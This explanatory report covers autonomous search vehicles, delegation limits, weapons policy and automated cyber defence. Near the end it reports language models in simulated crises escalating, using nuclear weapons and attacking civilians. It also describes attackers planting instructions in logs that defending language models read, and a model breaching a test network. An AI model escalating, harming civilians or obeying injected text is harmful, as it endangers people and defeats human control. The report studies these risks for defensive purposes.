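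A relay drone keeps the boat in contact but doesn't help it deal with the container. For that, the boat needs permission to steer itself, which can be given without also letting it choose where to search.

### Dividing a search without a central planner

Vehicles that lose contact with headquarters still have to divide the search areas among themselves. They can do this by auction, in which each vehicle calculates its own value for each area and exchanges bids with any vehicle in radio range. A standard method is the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which Choi, Brunet and How (2009) introduced in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*. A bundle is the list of tasks one vehicle has claimed, in the order it claimed them.

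Suppose two drones and the boat have three areas to search. The table gives each vehicle's percent chance of finding the raft in each area if it goes there first. An area it reaches second is worth half as much, and no vehicle may claim more than two areas.

| Vehicle | North | Middle | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 30 | 24 | 10 |
| Drone 2 | 26 | 22 | 14 |
| Boat | 12 | 20 | 16 |

Each vehicle starts its bundle with the area worth most to it, then adds the area worth most as a second stop. It may bid on an area only if it can beat the highest bid it has on record for that area. The vehicles then compare records and keep the highest bid for each area. A vehicle that has been outbid on an area removes it from its bundle, along with everything it added afterwards, and bids again. The auction ends when the records stop changing.

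| Round | Drone 1 | Drone 2 | Boat | Highest bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North 30, middle 12 | North 26, middle 11 | Middle 20, south 8 | Drone 1 north, boat middle and south |
| 2 | North 30 | Middle 22 | Middle 20, south 8 | Drone 1 north, Drone 2 middle, boat south |
| 3 | North 30 | Middle 22 | South 16 | One area each |

In round 2, the boat loses the middle to Drone 2 and also has to drop the south, because its bid of 8 there assumed it would search the middle first. It can now go directly to the south, so it bids 16. The final total is 68 points, the best possible here.

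The algorithm does not always find the best division of tasks. Suppose one drone is worth 30 points in the north and 28 in the south, and another is worth 29 in the north and 2 in the south. The first drone wins the north with 30 and the south with half of 28, for a total of 44. Sending the first drone south and the second north would have given 57. Choi and colleagues proved that the total is at least half of the best possible, provided that a task never becomes more valuable to a vehicle because it has taken on others. This condition fails when, for example, searching one area shows where to look in the next, which makes the second area more valuable.

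### One broken link

Suppose the boat loses contact after round 1. Its record still shows it winning the middle with 20, while the drones' records show Drone 2 winning it with 22, so the boat and Drone 2 both search the middle. The boat then reaches the south late, where it adds 8 points instead of 16. If the second search of the middle adds nothing, the total falls from 68 to 60.

If the link breaks after the auction has finished, the vehicles can leave an area unsearched. Suppose the boat's engine then fails. The drones' records still show the boat's bid of 16 for the south, which neither drone can beat, so neither takes over the search there.

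A common remedy is to let a claim expire unless the vehicle renews it. After ten minutes without hearing from the boat, for example, Drone 2 could add the south to its list, where it would be worth 7 points. But the same rule would send Drone 2 south even if the boat were still searching there and was only out of range. A shorter expiry time leaves fewer gaps in the search but duplicates more work. In a rescue, duplicated work is usually better than a gap, unless two vehicles might collide over the same raft.

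The auction also relies on accurate bids. A drone can win an area it cannot reach if its fuel gauge is faulty or an intruder has altered its software.

### Writing delegation limits

An auction assigns vehicles to locations, but delegation limits have to set what each vehicle may do on arrival. The vehicle must be able to check each limit with its own sensors. It can check "stay two kilometres from land", for example, but not "take care near the coast". The limits also need to specify what the vehicle does when it can no longer keep to them.

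| Limit | Rule for a search drone | If the drone cannot keep to it |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Stay inside the search box | Turn back; if its position is uncertain, climb and hold |
| Time | Search until 08:00, or until it has just enough fuel to get home | Return |
| Target | Approach only heat sources of human size | Log the source and fly on |
| Action | Descend and photograph, but drop nothing | Ask before doing anything else |
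| Confidence | Estimate at least a one in five chance of a person | Ask; after two minutes without an answer, log the source and fly on |

Holding position, returning and asking each fail in different circumstances. A drone can circle safely for a while, but a boat that stops its engine may drift onto rocks. Returning protects the vehicle but may abandon the people in the water. Asking is useless without a link. A fallback must not depend on whatever has failed, so a drone that has lost satellite navigation needs another way home, such as a compass heading.

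The staff can set the confidence limit more easily by converting it into time. If each descent takes four minutes and the software's estimates are accurate, a drone that investigates spots with a one in five chance will spend about 20 minutes for each person it finds. An officer willing to spend 40 minutes per person should set the limit at one in ten.

Limits on each action do not limit how many actions a vehicle takes. A drone could make thirty permitted descents to look at seals and have no battery left for the raft. The staff therefore also needs to set a maximum number of descents per hour, after which the drone must request approval or return to its planned route.

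### How many vehicles one person can supervise

The roboticists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple estimate, called fan-out:

number of vehicles = 1 + (time a vehicle can work unattended / time it then needs from a person)

If a drone can work alone for ten minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one operator could supervise at most eleven such drones. That would keep the operator busy every second, and in practice several drones can need attention at once. *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007) suggests that performance drops once an operator is busy more than 70 per cent of the time. On that basis, one person could supervise about seven of these drones.

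Cummings and Guerlain had 42 U.S. Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight, with 8, 12 or 16 missiles each. Participants performed significantly worse and had significantly less situational awareness with 16. The missiles flew themselves, so one person probably couldn't manage as many vehicles that need more help.

In November 2021, at the final field exercise of DARPA's OFFSET programme, one person commanded a swarm of more than 100 air and ground robots at a U.S. Army urban training site. Adams and colleagues, in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, report that the commander's estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions. The commander directed groups, for instance by ordering several robots to surround a building, and could not have approved each robot's movements. This evidence comes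 from only one commander, who was on the team that built the system.

Use in war has been more modest. In September 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian forces had used Swarmer's swarm software more than 100 times, typically with three drones and sometimes with up to eight. People chose the target area, and the drones coordinated when each would strike. A mission took three people instead of nine, which is still about one person per drone.

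The right number also changes during a mission. If bad weather cuts the time a drone can work alone from ten minutes to four, the fan-out falls from eleven to five, and an operator can control only three drones under the 70 per cent rule. An operator who already has seven will be overloaded. A headquarters should calculate the number for bad conditions, or decide in advance which drones will return when conditions worsen.

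### A veto needs time

A human on the loop can stop a vehicle only after learning what it is about to do and before the action becomes irreversible. Suppose a small drone appears from behind a hill and leaves its target ten seconds to respond. A defence system needs two seconds to identify and jam it, and an officer needs six to notice a mistake and press "stop". If the system acts at once, it finishes four seconds before the officer can intervene.

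The system could wait six seconds for either an objection or approval and still finish in eight. The two arrangements would then differ only if the officer did nothing, in which case a system with a human on the loop would act and one with a human in the loop would not. The better choice depends on whether a missed drone or a wrongly jammed one would do more harm. With a time budget of five seconds, neither arrangement gives this officer a real say.

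Extra time helps little without independent information, which the Patriot crews of 2003 lacked. The problem grows with the number of vehicles, because a supervisor of 100 robots looks mainly at those the software flags, and the software may never flag a robot that makes an error with high confidence. A supervisor could catch some of these errors by inspecting a few unflagged robots at random.

### Directive 3000.09

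None of the rescue vehicles is armed, so the headquarters must write most of its own limits. In the United States, armed vehicles come under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not specify a level.

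The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review the systems it covers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the Pentagon's policy and research chiefs and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a covered system before formal development. The policy chief, the vice chairman and the acquisition chief must then approve it before forces can field it. The policy does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, although many people assume it does one or the other. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that it did neither even before the 2023 revision.

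The directive also requires an autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator. Some defences are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that protect crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other objects. The directive does not cover cyber systems. Michael Horowitz, then the official in charge of the policy, told reporters that other policies covered them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

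It is hard to judge how strict the review is in practice. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that it was unclear whether any weapon had ever gone through it. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told the outlet that the clearer procedure was meant partly as a "green light", because project managers would know which criteria to satisfy. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Congress now requires notice of any waiver within 30 days, including the reason and expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. Forces may already have used the weapon by the time lawmakers receive the notice.

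The directive is now under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year. No version newer than the 2023 one appears to be public. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that people can control. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", but doesn't specify how much time a person must have to do so.

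The biggest dispute about the revision is over what counts as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Under the present definition, a single click of approval can keep such software from being classed as autonomous, even if the person approving has checked almost nothing. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions, but either approach would have to address this kind of cursory approval.

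The Pentagon is meanwhile building an Autonomous Warfare Command to use these systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it in the autumn of 2026, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for firming up the plan (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### The UN talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the law of war, including the duty to take precautions, applies to anyone who uses them. States have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one state can block a decision.

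The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will instead "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led the push for a binding protocol.

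The majority gave up a lot in the final wording. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes a draft from about two o'clock on the last morning that would have had states "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

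Switzerland's ambassador, who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward", and it does at least commit states to drafting a text. But Russia and the United States can still block that text in 2028. Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts enough states to make a separate treaty plausible, though JURIST describes the 98 as supporting or merely open to negotiating one. States have already made separate treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, but neither Russia nor the United States joined them. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could also leave out some of the forces most likely to use them.

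### Is delegation necessary?

The case for delegation is strongest in close defence. If thirty small drones approach a ship and the crew has 50 seconds, one officer approving each response has less than two seconds per drone. Requiring that approval would let some drones through. Supporters can add that a commander still exercises judgement, but earlier, when deciding whether to switch the system on and setting the area, the kinds of target and the period.

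That argument justifies only a narrow permission. A ship's crew can often tell which objects are coming towards it, and the threat ends when the attack does. A vehicle searching a town for people to attack faces no such deadline, and its operators can usually wait. Deciding in advance also works only if conditions stay close to those the commander expected. A setting that suits a missile raid can be dangerous an hour later, when friendly aircraft are returning, so the permission should expire unless somebody renews it.

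In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues from experience against delegating decisions to machines. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon of U.S. Army Rangers in Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight, when intercepted radio messages, the snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated an enemy in the same place. Ramos authorised them to fire, but the location was wrong and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped, but that a machine should not have made the decision. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos argues that a soldier can weigh the context, while software can only compare the image with patterns it has learned.

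The story shows that human judgement fails too, since a person with good information and long training made the mistake. Ramos gives no error rates to show whether a machine would have failed more often, and software may also improve at reading such scenes. But one soldier's misreading of a street affects only that street, whereas a fault in software that runs on 500 vehicles can appear in all of them on the same day. Ramos also told the commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own. A commander who delegates the decision to a machine can also accept responsibility, but may not be able to explain why the machine fired.

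Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as the open ocean or structured airspace. Even this may be too optimistic, since the Patriot and *Vincennes* errors both involved aircraft in flight. An empty sky makes an object easier to detect, but the crew still has to work out what it is. The two cases don't show that people do better than machines, since the software was wrong in one and the crew in the other.

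Spoljaric (*ICRC president*, 2026) told the UN Security Council in November that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control. Applying that principle means asking what a person could still have noticed and changed, not just whether someone approved.

An opponent may also try to exploit the limits a force sets. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it was balancing rapid adoption against the risk of foreign manipulation designed to cause friendly fire or civilian harm. For example, an enemy who learns that a defence system fires at anything fast and low could try to make it fire on a friendly aircraft. Keeping the limits secret would help for a while, but an opponent can learn much about them by sending cheap drones and watching which ones the system attacks.

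## Choosing responses to cyber attacks in real time

Delegation limits matter on a computer network too, because an intruder can spread before anyone approves a response. CrowdStrike (2026), a U.S. security company, tracks breakout time, the time criminal intruders take to move from the first system they enter to another. In 2025 the average was 29 minutes, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike calls this a 65 per cent increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The company sells protection against such intruders, and its average covers only those who reached a second system. Even so, if the officer who approves responses takes forty minutes to reach by telephone, an intruder moving at the average speed will have entered a second system before the officer answers.

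AI may shorten these times. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised the institute's hardest simulated network in all 12 runs, with the model's safeguards off and nobody defending the network, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

Real attacks have been slower to change. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates in September, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agency said that AI made attackers faster and more persistent, but that they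 were still exploiting familiar weaknesses. Fixing those weaknesses helps even when defenders respond slowly.

### Five responses and their side effects

In cyber defence, a course of action is a plan for what to do to which machines and accounts, when and in what order. Most plans combine a few basic responses.

| Response | What it does | A possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | Records more of what a machine or account does | The intruder gets more time |
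| Block | Refuses traffic from an address or account | Legitimate users of that address lose access |
| Isolate | Cuts a machine off from the network | Services that depend on the machine stop |
| Restore | Wipes a machine and reinstalls a clean copy | Recent work and evidence disappear |
| Deceive | Sets up decoys that no legitimate user needs | Staff who stumble on a decoy set off false alarms |

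Gao, Hammar and Li (2026), in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, estimate that isolating a machine may take a few seconds, while scanning and reconfiguring the affected systems can take around half an hour.

The side effects are harder to predict, because machines often depend on one another in ways nobody has written down. Suppose the port's team isolates a server that stores charts, without knowing that it also checks passwords for the rescue boat's radio link. This stops the intruder, but the radio operators can no longer log in. These dependencies can change whenever somebody installs new software, whereas a boat's turning circle is much the same on every trip. Alberts points out that cyber defences, like cyber attacks, limit what a force's systems can do. A successful defence can therefore stop a headquarters from commanding as it had planned.

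NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* argues that defenders can't use AI the way attackers can. One reason may be that an attacker doesn't have to keep the port running.

The order of the responses also matters. In Gao and colleagues' paper, the example plan for a server infected with ransomware is to disconnect the server, look for other infected machines, copy the server's disk and only then wipe it. Wiping it first would destroy the evidence of how the intruder got in, and the restored server might have the same weakness. The paper also cites a survey in which more than 60 per cent of organisations took over 100 days to recover from an incident. Isolating a machine in seconds can stop an intruder from spreading, but most of the recovery work remains to be done.

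### The loop of an automated defender

An automated defender repeats five steps. First, it detects something unusual, such as an account at the port logging in from an unfamiliar address. Second, it estimates the state of the system, for instance a 30 per cent chance that an intruder controls the account and a smaller chance that the intruder has reached the chart server. Third, it chooses responses, perhaps blocking the account and watching the server. Fourth, it sends the commands. Fifth, it checks whether the account is still active and whether the radio operators can still log in, and uses the results as evidence in the next round.

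Automated defenders differ mainly in how they choose a response. *COHORT* (2026), a paper on hardening computer networks, distinguishes scripts that follow fixed steps, planners that reason from a model of the network, agents trained by reinforcement learning, and language models that draw on general knowledge of security. According to *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026), organisations already use scripts that isolate machines without human approval. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in real use that learned its responses by reinforcement learning.

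Rice and colleagues' study also shows why the defender needs to check its work. In the simulator they examined, restoring a machine takes five time steps. If a supervisor sends a new order while a defender is still busy, the simulator drops it without an error message. The researchers added a simple supervising program that ordered two published defenders to restore compromised machines. One defender carried out 61 per cent of the orders and the other 36 per cent. When the program waited until a defender was free before sending it an order, both carried out 99 per cent.

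This fault is specific to one simulator, but orders can also get lost on a real network. An officer who clicks "restore" and sees no error may assume the machine is clean. The screen should show that the machine has restarted from the clean copy, not just that the order was sent.

### When to isolate a machine

A defender rarely knows for certain that an intruder controls a machine, so it needs a rule for how sure to be before isolating it. Let *p* be the probability that the machine is compromised, *C* the cost of a needless isolation, and *L* the loss from leaving an intruder in place. Isolation wastes *C* if the machine is clean, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Leaving the machine connected has an expected cost of p × L. Isolation is the cheaper choice when:

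p > C / (C + L)

For an office laptop, *C* might be 1 and *L* 19. The threshold is then 1/20, or 5 per cent, so the software should isolate the laptop even when it is probably clean. Needlessly isolating the computer that flies a drone could cause a crash, so *C* is higher. If *C* and *L* are both 10, the threshold is 50 per cent.

The same alert can therefore justify different responses. Suppose one machine in a thousand is compromised, and a detector flags 90 per cent of compromised machines and 1 per cent of clean ones. Among a thousand machines, it will flag about one compromised machine and ten clean ones, so a flagged machine has roughly an 8 per cent chance of being compromised. That chance is high enough to justify isolating a laptop but far too low to justify isolating a drone's flight computer.

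About ten of the eleven isolated laptops would be clean. Isolating them is still worthwhile if each user loses an hour, but the total harm could be much greater if all ten belong to the rescue staff on the night of a search. The formula treats each machine separately, so someone has to add a limit on isolating machines that do the same job.

It also assumes that isolating a compromised machine does no harm. This makes little difference for the laptop, but a drone may crash without its flight computer whether or not an intruder is inside it. If the harm from isolation is 10 in both cases, isolation is worthwhile only when p × 10 is greater than 10, which is impossible. The defender would do better with a milder response, such as switching to a backup computer or refusing new radio commands. Once the drone has landed, *C* might fall to 1, and with *L* still at 10, the threshold would be 9 per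 cent.

### Defenders aboard vehicles

A vehicle out of radio contact may have to make this choice itself. In 2018 the NATO research group IST-152 published a design for software agents that would defend the computers aboard military vehicles and other equipment. The group assumed that hostile software would get in and that contact with human controllers would be unreliable, so each agent would sense, plan and act on its own, and cooperate with other agents when it could reach them. The group described the parts such an agent needs but did not measure how well one would work. The Defense Science Board's 2016 study also listed cyber-resilient military vehicles as a difficult research problem.

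The Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation (CAGE) challenges are public competitions that score researchers' automated defenders on a simulated, simplified version of the problem. The first two used a small company network, according to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023). In an early challenge, each defender faced three scripted attackers in games of 30, 50 and 100 steps, and its score was the total across all the games. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) reports that an agent trained by reinforcement learning clearly beat the simple alternatives, including one that only restored machines.

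The third challenge, described in *Canaries and Whistles* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2023), moved to a network of 18 drones that relay messages for people on the ground, for instance after a disaster. Every drone left the factory with hidden malware that the defenders cannot permanently remove. In each time step, there is a 5 per cent chance that the malware activates on a random drone, takes it over and starts to spread, block traffic, flood the network or intercept messages.

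The drones detect only half of the attempts to break into a neighbouring drone and never detect silent interception. A defender's attempt to retake a hijacked drone succeeds only three times in four and uses a tenth of the bandwidth of every drone along the route. The drones also mistake 15 per cent of these attempts to retake a drone for attacks.

Each drone sends one message per step, which makes 9,000 messages in a full 500-step game. A defence loses one point for every message that fails or that the malware intercepts, so scores range from 0 to −9,000. Hicks and colleagues averaged each score over 1,000 games.

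| Defence | Average score | Share of messages lost or intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| No malware, for comparison | −355 | 4% |
| Mixed team of rule-based and trained agents | −1,488 | 17% |
| Expert rules | −1,578 | 18% |
| Trained agents that exchange messages | −6,745 | 75% |
| Best of the organisers' simple rules | −7,397 | 82% |
| Trained agents without such messages | −7,618 | 85% |
| No defence | −8,292 | 92% |

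The expert rules far outperformed agents trained for 25 million steps. Under these rules, each healthy drone broadcasts its identity at every step. When the malware takes over a drone, its broadcasts stop. Neighbouring drones detect this, warn the others, and try to block or retake the compromised drone.

The trained agents could not have discovered this method, because the simulator showed them only the current step and not which neighbours had just gone quiet. Giving them that information raised the score of agents without messages slightly, to −6,884. Training them alongside rule-based drones, and gradually replacing the rule-based ones, helped much more. The best team had seven rule-based drones and eleven trained ones, but saved only about one message in a hundred more than the rules alone.

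Experts wrote these rules for this malware, so the rules might work poorly against other kinds. Still, the result suggests that anyone buying a trained defender should ask how it compares with a few good rules.

Scores in the fourth challenge, which returned to a company network, also require caution. Rice and colleagues found that the top two entries on its leaderboard were less than five points apart, while the uncertainty range for one defender's average score was about twenty points wide. When they replaced the standard attacker with one that reached full control faster and spent more time on disruption, the losses of two leading defenders rose about sixfold.

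### From simulator to network

Simulators leave out much of what makes a real network confusing, such as staff whose ordinary work looks suspicious. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained defensive agents in a simulator and then tested them on a more realistic network of 37 virtual machines, which ran on a training range built by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. Simulated employees sent emails and opened files while an automated attacker worked for two hours.

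The defenders could shut a machine down or block its traffic to other parts of the network. Penalties built up while an intruder held a machine or a defender kept one out of use.

| Defender, with employees active | Attacker that explores widely | Attacker with a single goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Simple rule: respond to every alert | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Trained agent | 14,270 | 13,205 |
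| Trained agent, with alert errors in training | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| People | 2,875 | 2,956 |

Against the attacker with a single goal, doing nothing beat every automated defender. The best defender reduced intrusion damage from 2,883 to 1,655 but caused 4,157 in disruption. It would have been worth using only if the test had weighted intrusion damage about 3.4 times as heavily relative to disruption. With no employees on the network, that threshold would have been about 1.25 times. Most of the difference came from false alarms. With employees present, each attack step that the software watched for had a 3.3 per cent chance of a false alert every 30 seconds, or about eight false alerts per step in two hours.

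The defenders also could not reconnect a machine once they had isolated it, so a false alarm in the first few minutes did harm until the end. A defender that could isolate a machine for ten minutes, investigate and release it would have a much lower *C*, so this test may understate what automation could do.

The human operators caused only about a fifth as much disruption as the best automated defender. But there were only five of them, and each protected only 37 machines. Few organisations could staff a large network with one operator for every 37 machines through the night. Speed might also matter more against a faster attacker. Software that checks for new events every 30 seconds could miss an entire 27-second breakout, and a person reading a dashboard would probably do no better.

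Training with errors made the automated defender wait more often. It waited in 94 per cent of its decisions, compared with 85 per cent for the agent trained on perfect alerts. Nyberg and colleagues still consider their approach far from practical for a real organisation, mainly because it is sensitive to false alerts.

### Language models as defenders

A language model can read logs and alerts as text, so nobody has to build a numerical model of the network first. It can also explain its choices in words. Armed forces are paying for some of this research; the U.S. Military Academy and DARPA, for example, supported *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (2026).

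Gao and colleagues built a defender around a fairly small language model that runs on ordinary hardware and was trained on 50,000 examples. The defender uses the logs to answer six yes-or-no questions about the recovery, such as whether the attack is contained, the evidence is safe and services are running again. It then proposes several actions, simulates each one until all six answers are yes, and picks the one with the fastest simulated recovery. If the next alerts differ from those it predicted, it revises its estimate of what the attacker is doing and plans again.

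On recorded incidents, this system recovered up to 23 per cent faster than leading general-purpose models. The comparison is useful, but an attacker in a recording cannot react to the defence. The model is also instructed never to change an answer from yes back to no, so its simulations cannot include an intruder who returns after the defender has declared the attack contained.

The system also minimises only recovery time, not the harm its actions do to people using the network. A plan that isolates the chart server in five seconds would score very well, even if it cut off the rescue boat. Trying a plan on a working copy of the network, known as a digital twin, may reveal such effects. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) combines this approach with AI agents. The twin would reveal the lost radio link only if it included the link's dependence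 on the server.

A defender like this could be hard to use on a drone without a data link. The small model can run on board, but Gao and colleagues used GPT-5.2, a much larger OpenAI model, to revise the view of the attacker. The drone would need another way to do that step.

### Attackers who provoke a response

An attacker who cannot shut down the port's radio link may be able to trick the port's own defence into doing so. If the software isolates any machine with a 5 per cent chance of being compromised, a little false evidence may be enough. Nyberg and colleagues warn that automated defenders may give attackers new opportunities, and Hicks and colleagues expect attackers to turn the drones' warning system against its users. For example, a hijacked drone could send false warnings about its neighbours, leading healthy drones to block one another.

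The best protection against misleading alerts is to consider how easily an outsider could have caused them. An alert that anyone on the internet can set off is weak evidence that a particular machine is compromised. An unexpected change to a protected file on that machine is much stronger evidence. Before isolating anything important, the defender could require two kinds of evidence that an attacker would find hard to fake together.

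An hourly limit on isolations, like the one on a drone's descents, also helps. With a limit of five, a wave of false alarms can isolate only five machines in an hour before a person has to approve any more. That person may approve whatever the software proposes, particularly at night, so the port should also name a few machines, such as those that run the radio link, that the software may never isolate on its own.

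Language models are also vulnerable because an attacker may have written some of the text they read. CrowdStrike reports that in 2025 attackers inserted malicious instructions into generative AI tools at more than 90 organisations. A defending model could encounter such instructions in the logs it reads. A separate program should therefore enforce the limits on what the model may do, so that nothing written in a log can change them.

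### Effects outside one's own network

The responses described so far all take place on the defender's own network. Software might also trace an attack to an outside computer and try to disable it, but intruders often work through other people's machines. The address in the port's logs could belong to a computer at a hospital whose staff know nothing about the attack. Disabling that computer might harm patients and barely slow the intruder, who can switch to another one.

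The owner of a network can normally authorise a response on it, but an ally or commercial provider must agree to any response on its network. In Britain and the United States, the law generally forbids private companies from breaking into someone else's computer, even to stop an attack. U.S. military doctrine separates defensive measures inside a protected network from "response actions" outside it, which need a separate military order. Directive 3000.09 does not apply, because it excludes cyber systems.

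The simplest safeguard is to give an automated defender no passwords or permissions that work outside its own network. It can still block traffic at the port's boundary, collect evidence and draft a request to the internet provider or the responsible commander. An answer may well take longer than 29 minutes, so the team needs a way to contain the intruder while it waits.

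## When opposing forces both use fast automated decisions

An automated system that stays within its own limits can still provoke one on the other side. Suppose the raft has drifted to the edge of a neighbouring country's waters, where a patrol ship jams radio signals it does not recognise. The search drone's radio raises its power when it meets interference, and the ship's jammer raises its power when it picks up a stronger signal. Both devices work as designed, but after several rounds the noise drowns out the homing signal from the raft's beacon, which both crews would have wanted to hear.

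### Answering at k times the strength

Suppose each side answers the other's last move at *k* times its strength:

strength after n answers = starting strength × kⁿ

The exchange dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In the table, the beacon is assumed to become inaudible when the noise exceeds 20 times its starting strength.

| k | Strength after 8 answers | Answers until the beacon is lost | Time at 5 minutes per answer | Time at 5 seconds per answer |
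|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | Never | – | – |
| 1 | 1 | Never | – | – |
| 1.2 | 4.3 | 17 | 85 minutes | 85 seconds |
| 1.5 | 25.6 | 8 | 40 minutes | 40 seconds |
| 2 | 256 | 5 | 25 minutes | 25 seconds |

Suppose *k* is 1.5 and the duty officer needs six minutes to notice the pattern and turn the radio down. If crews adjust the power by hand every five minutes, only one adjustment will have been made by then. If machines adjust it every five seconds, the beacon will have been inaudible for more than five minutes.

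The responses can grow even if neither side intends them to. If each device tries to match the other's strength exactly but overestimates it by 20 per cent, *k* is 1.2. A test of either device on its own might miss this, because a 20 per cent error looks harmless when no other device is responding to it.

If the two sides answer at different strengths, the product of their multipliers determines whether the noise grows or fades. If a drone answers with 1.5 times the noise it receives and a ship answers with 0.6 times, each full round multiplies the noise by 0.9, so it fades. One side can therefore stop the growth alone, but it must accept that the other will be louder for a while.

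Real forces choose between different kinds of moves, and they may respond more cautiously as the danger rises. The model is still useful because it identifies the strength and speed of a system's responses as two things to measure before connecting the system to anything that can provoke an opponent.

### The flash crash of 2010

The best-documented case of such a spiral comes from finance. On 6 May 2010, a U.S. stock market crash erased roughly a trillion dollars in minutes, according to White (2026), the deputy director of the Army War College's Center for Strategic Leadership. White blames competing high-frequency trading programs, which trade in fractions of a second.

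The account U.S. regulators published later that year begins with a slower program, which a fund company used to sell a large number of futures, contracts whose price follows the stock market. The program sold more whenever trading was heavier, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This made trading heavier, so the fund's program sold faster. A five-second automatic halt in the futures market gave buyers time to return, and most share prices were close to normal again about 15 minutes later. The exchanges then cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

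White imagines the same kind of escalation between nuclear-armed states and calls it an "algorithmic flash war". In this scenario, a faulty sensor or a planted signal causes one side's software to make a high-confidence but wrong prediction. The prediction triggers a pre-emptive action, which then triggers the other side's software.

The comparison with the market crash fits the mechanism, but armed conflict lacks close equivalents to almost everything that ended the crash. An exchange can halt all trading at once and cancel trades, but no outside authority can halt two armed forces or undo the sinking of a ship. Falling prices also attract buyers, whereas a weakened opponent may attract another attack.

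A flash war is less likely in a purely physical exchange, because ships and aircraft take minutes or hours to move, which usually leaves people some time to intervene. The analogy with a stock-market flash crash fits jamming, cyber operations and missile defence much better than it fits the movement of an army.

### Language models in simulated crises

Designers choose a jammer's *k*, but nobody sets one for a language model, so researchers put models into simulated crises to see how they respond. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two early experiments from 2024, which used GPT-4-generation models. In the first, models ran invented countries. Most escalated, suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In the second, a simulated crisis between the United States and China, models could be more aggressive than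 national security experts, and the models' answers shifted when the scenario changed.

In 2025, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* reported on 90 simulated crises across three regions, in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acted for the opposing countries. All three models attacked civilian objects, which the law of war forbids, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Llama averaged 3.47 such attacks per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The average score for expected civilian harm rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. An exchange with *k* above 1 would produce a rise like this, but the rise alone doesn't show that each side was responding to the other.

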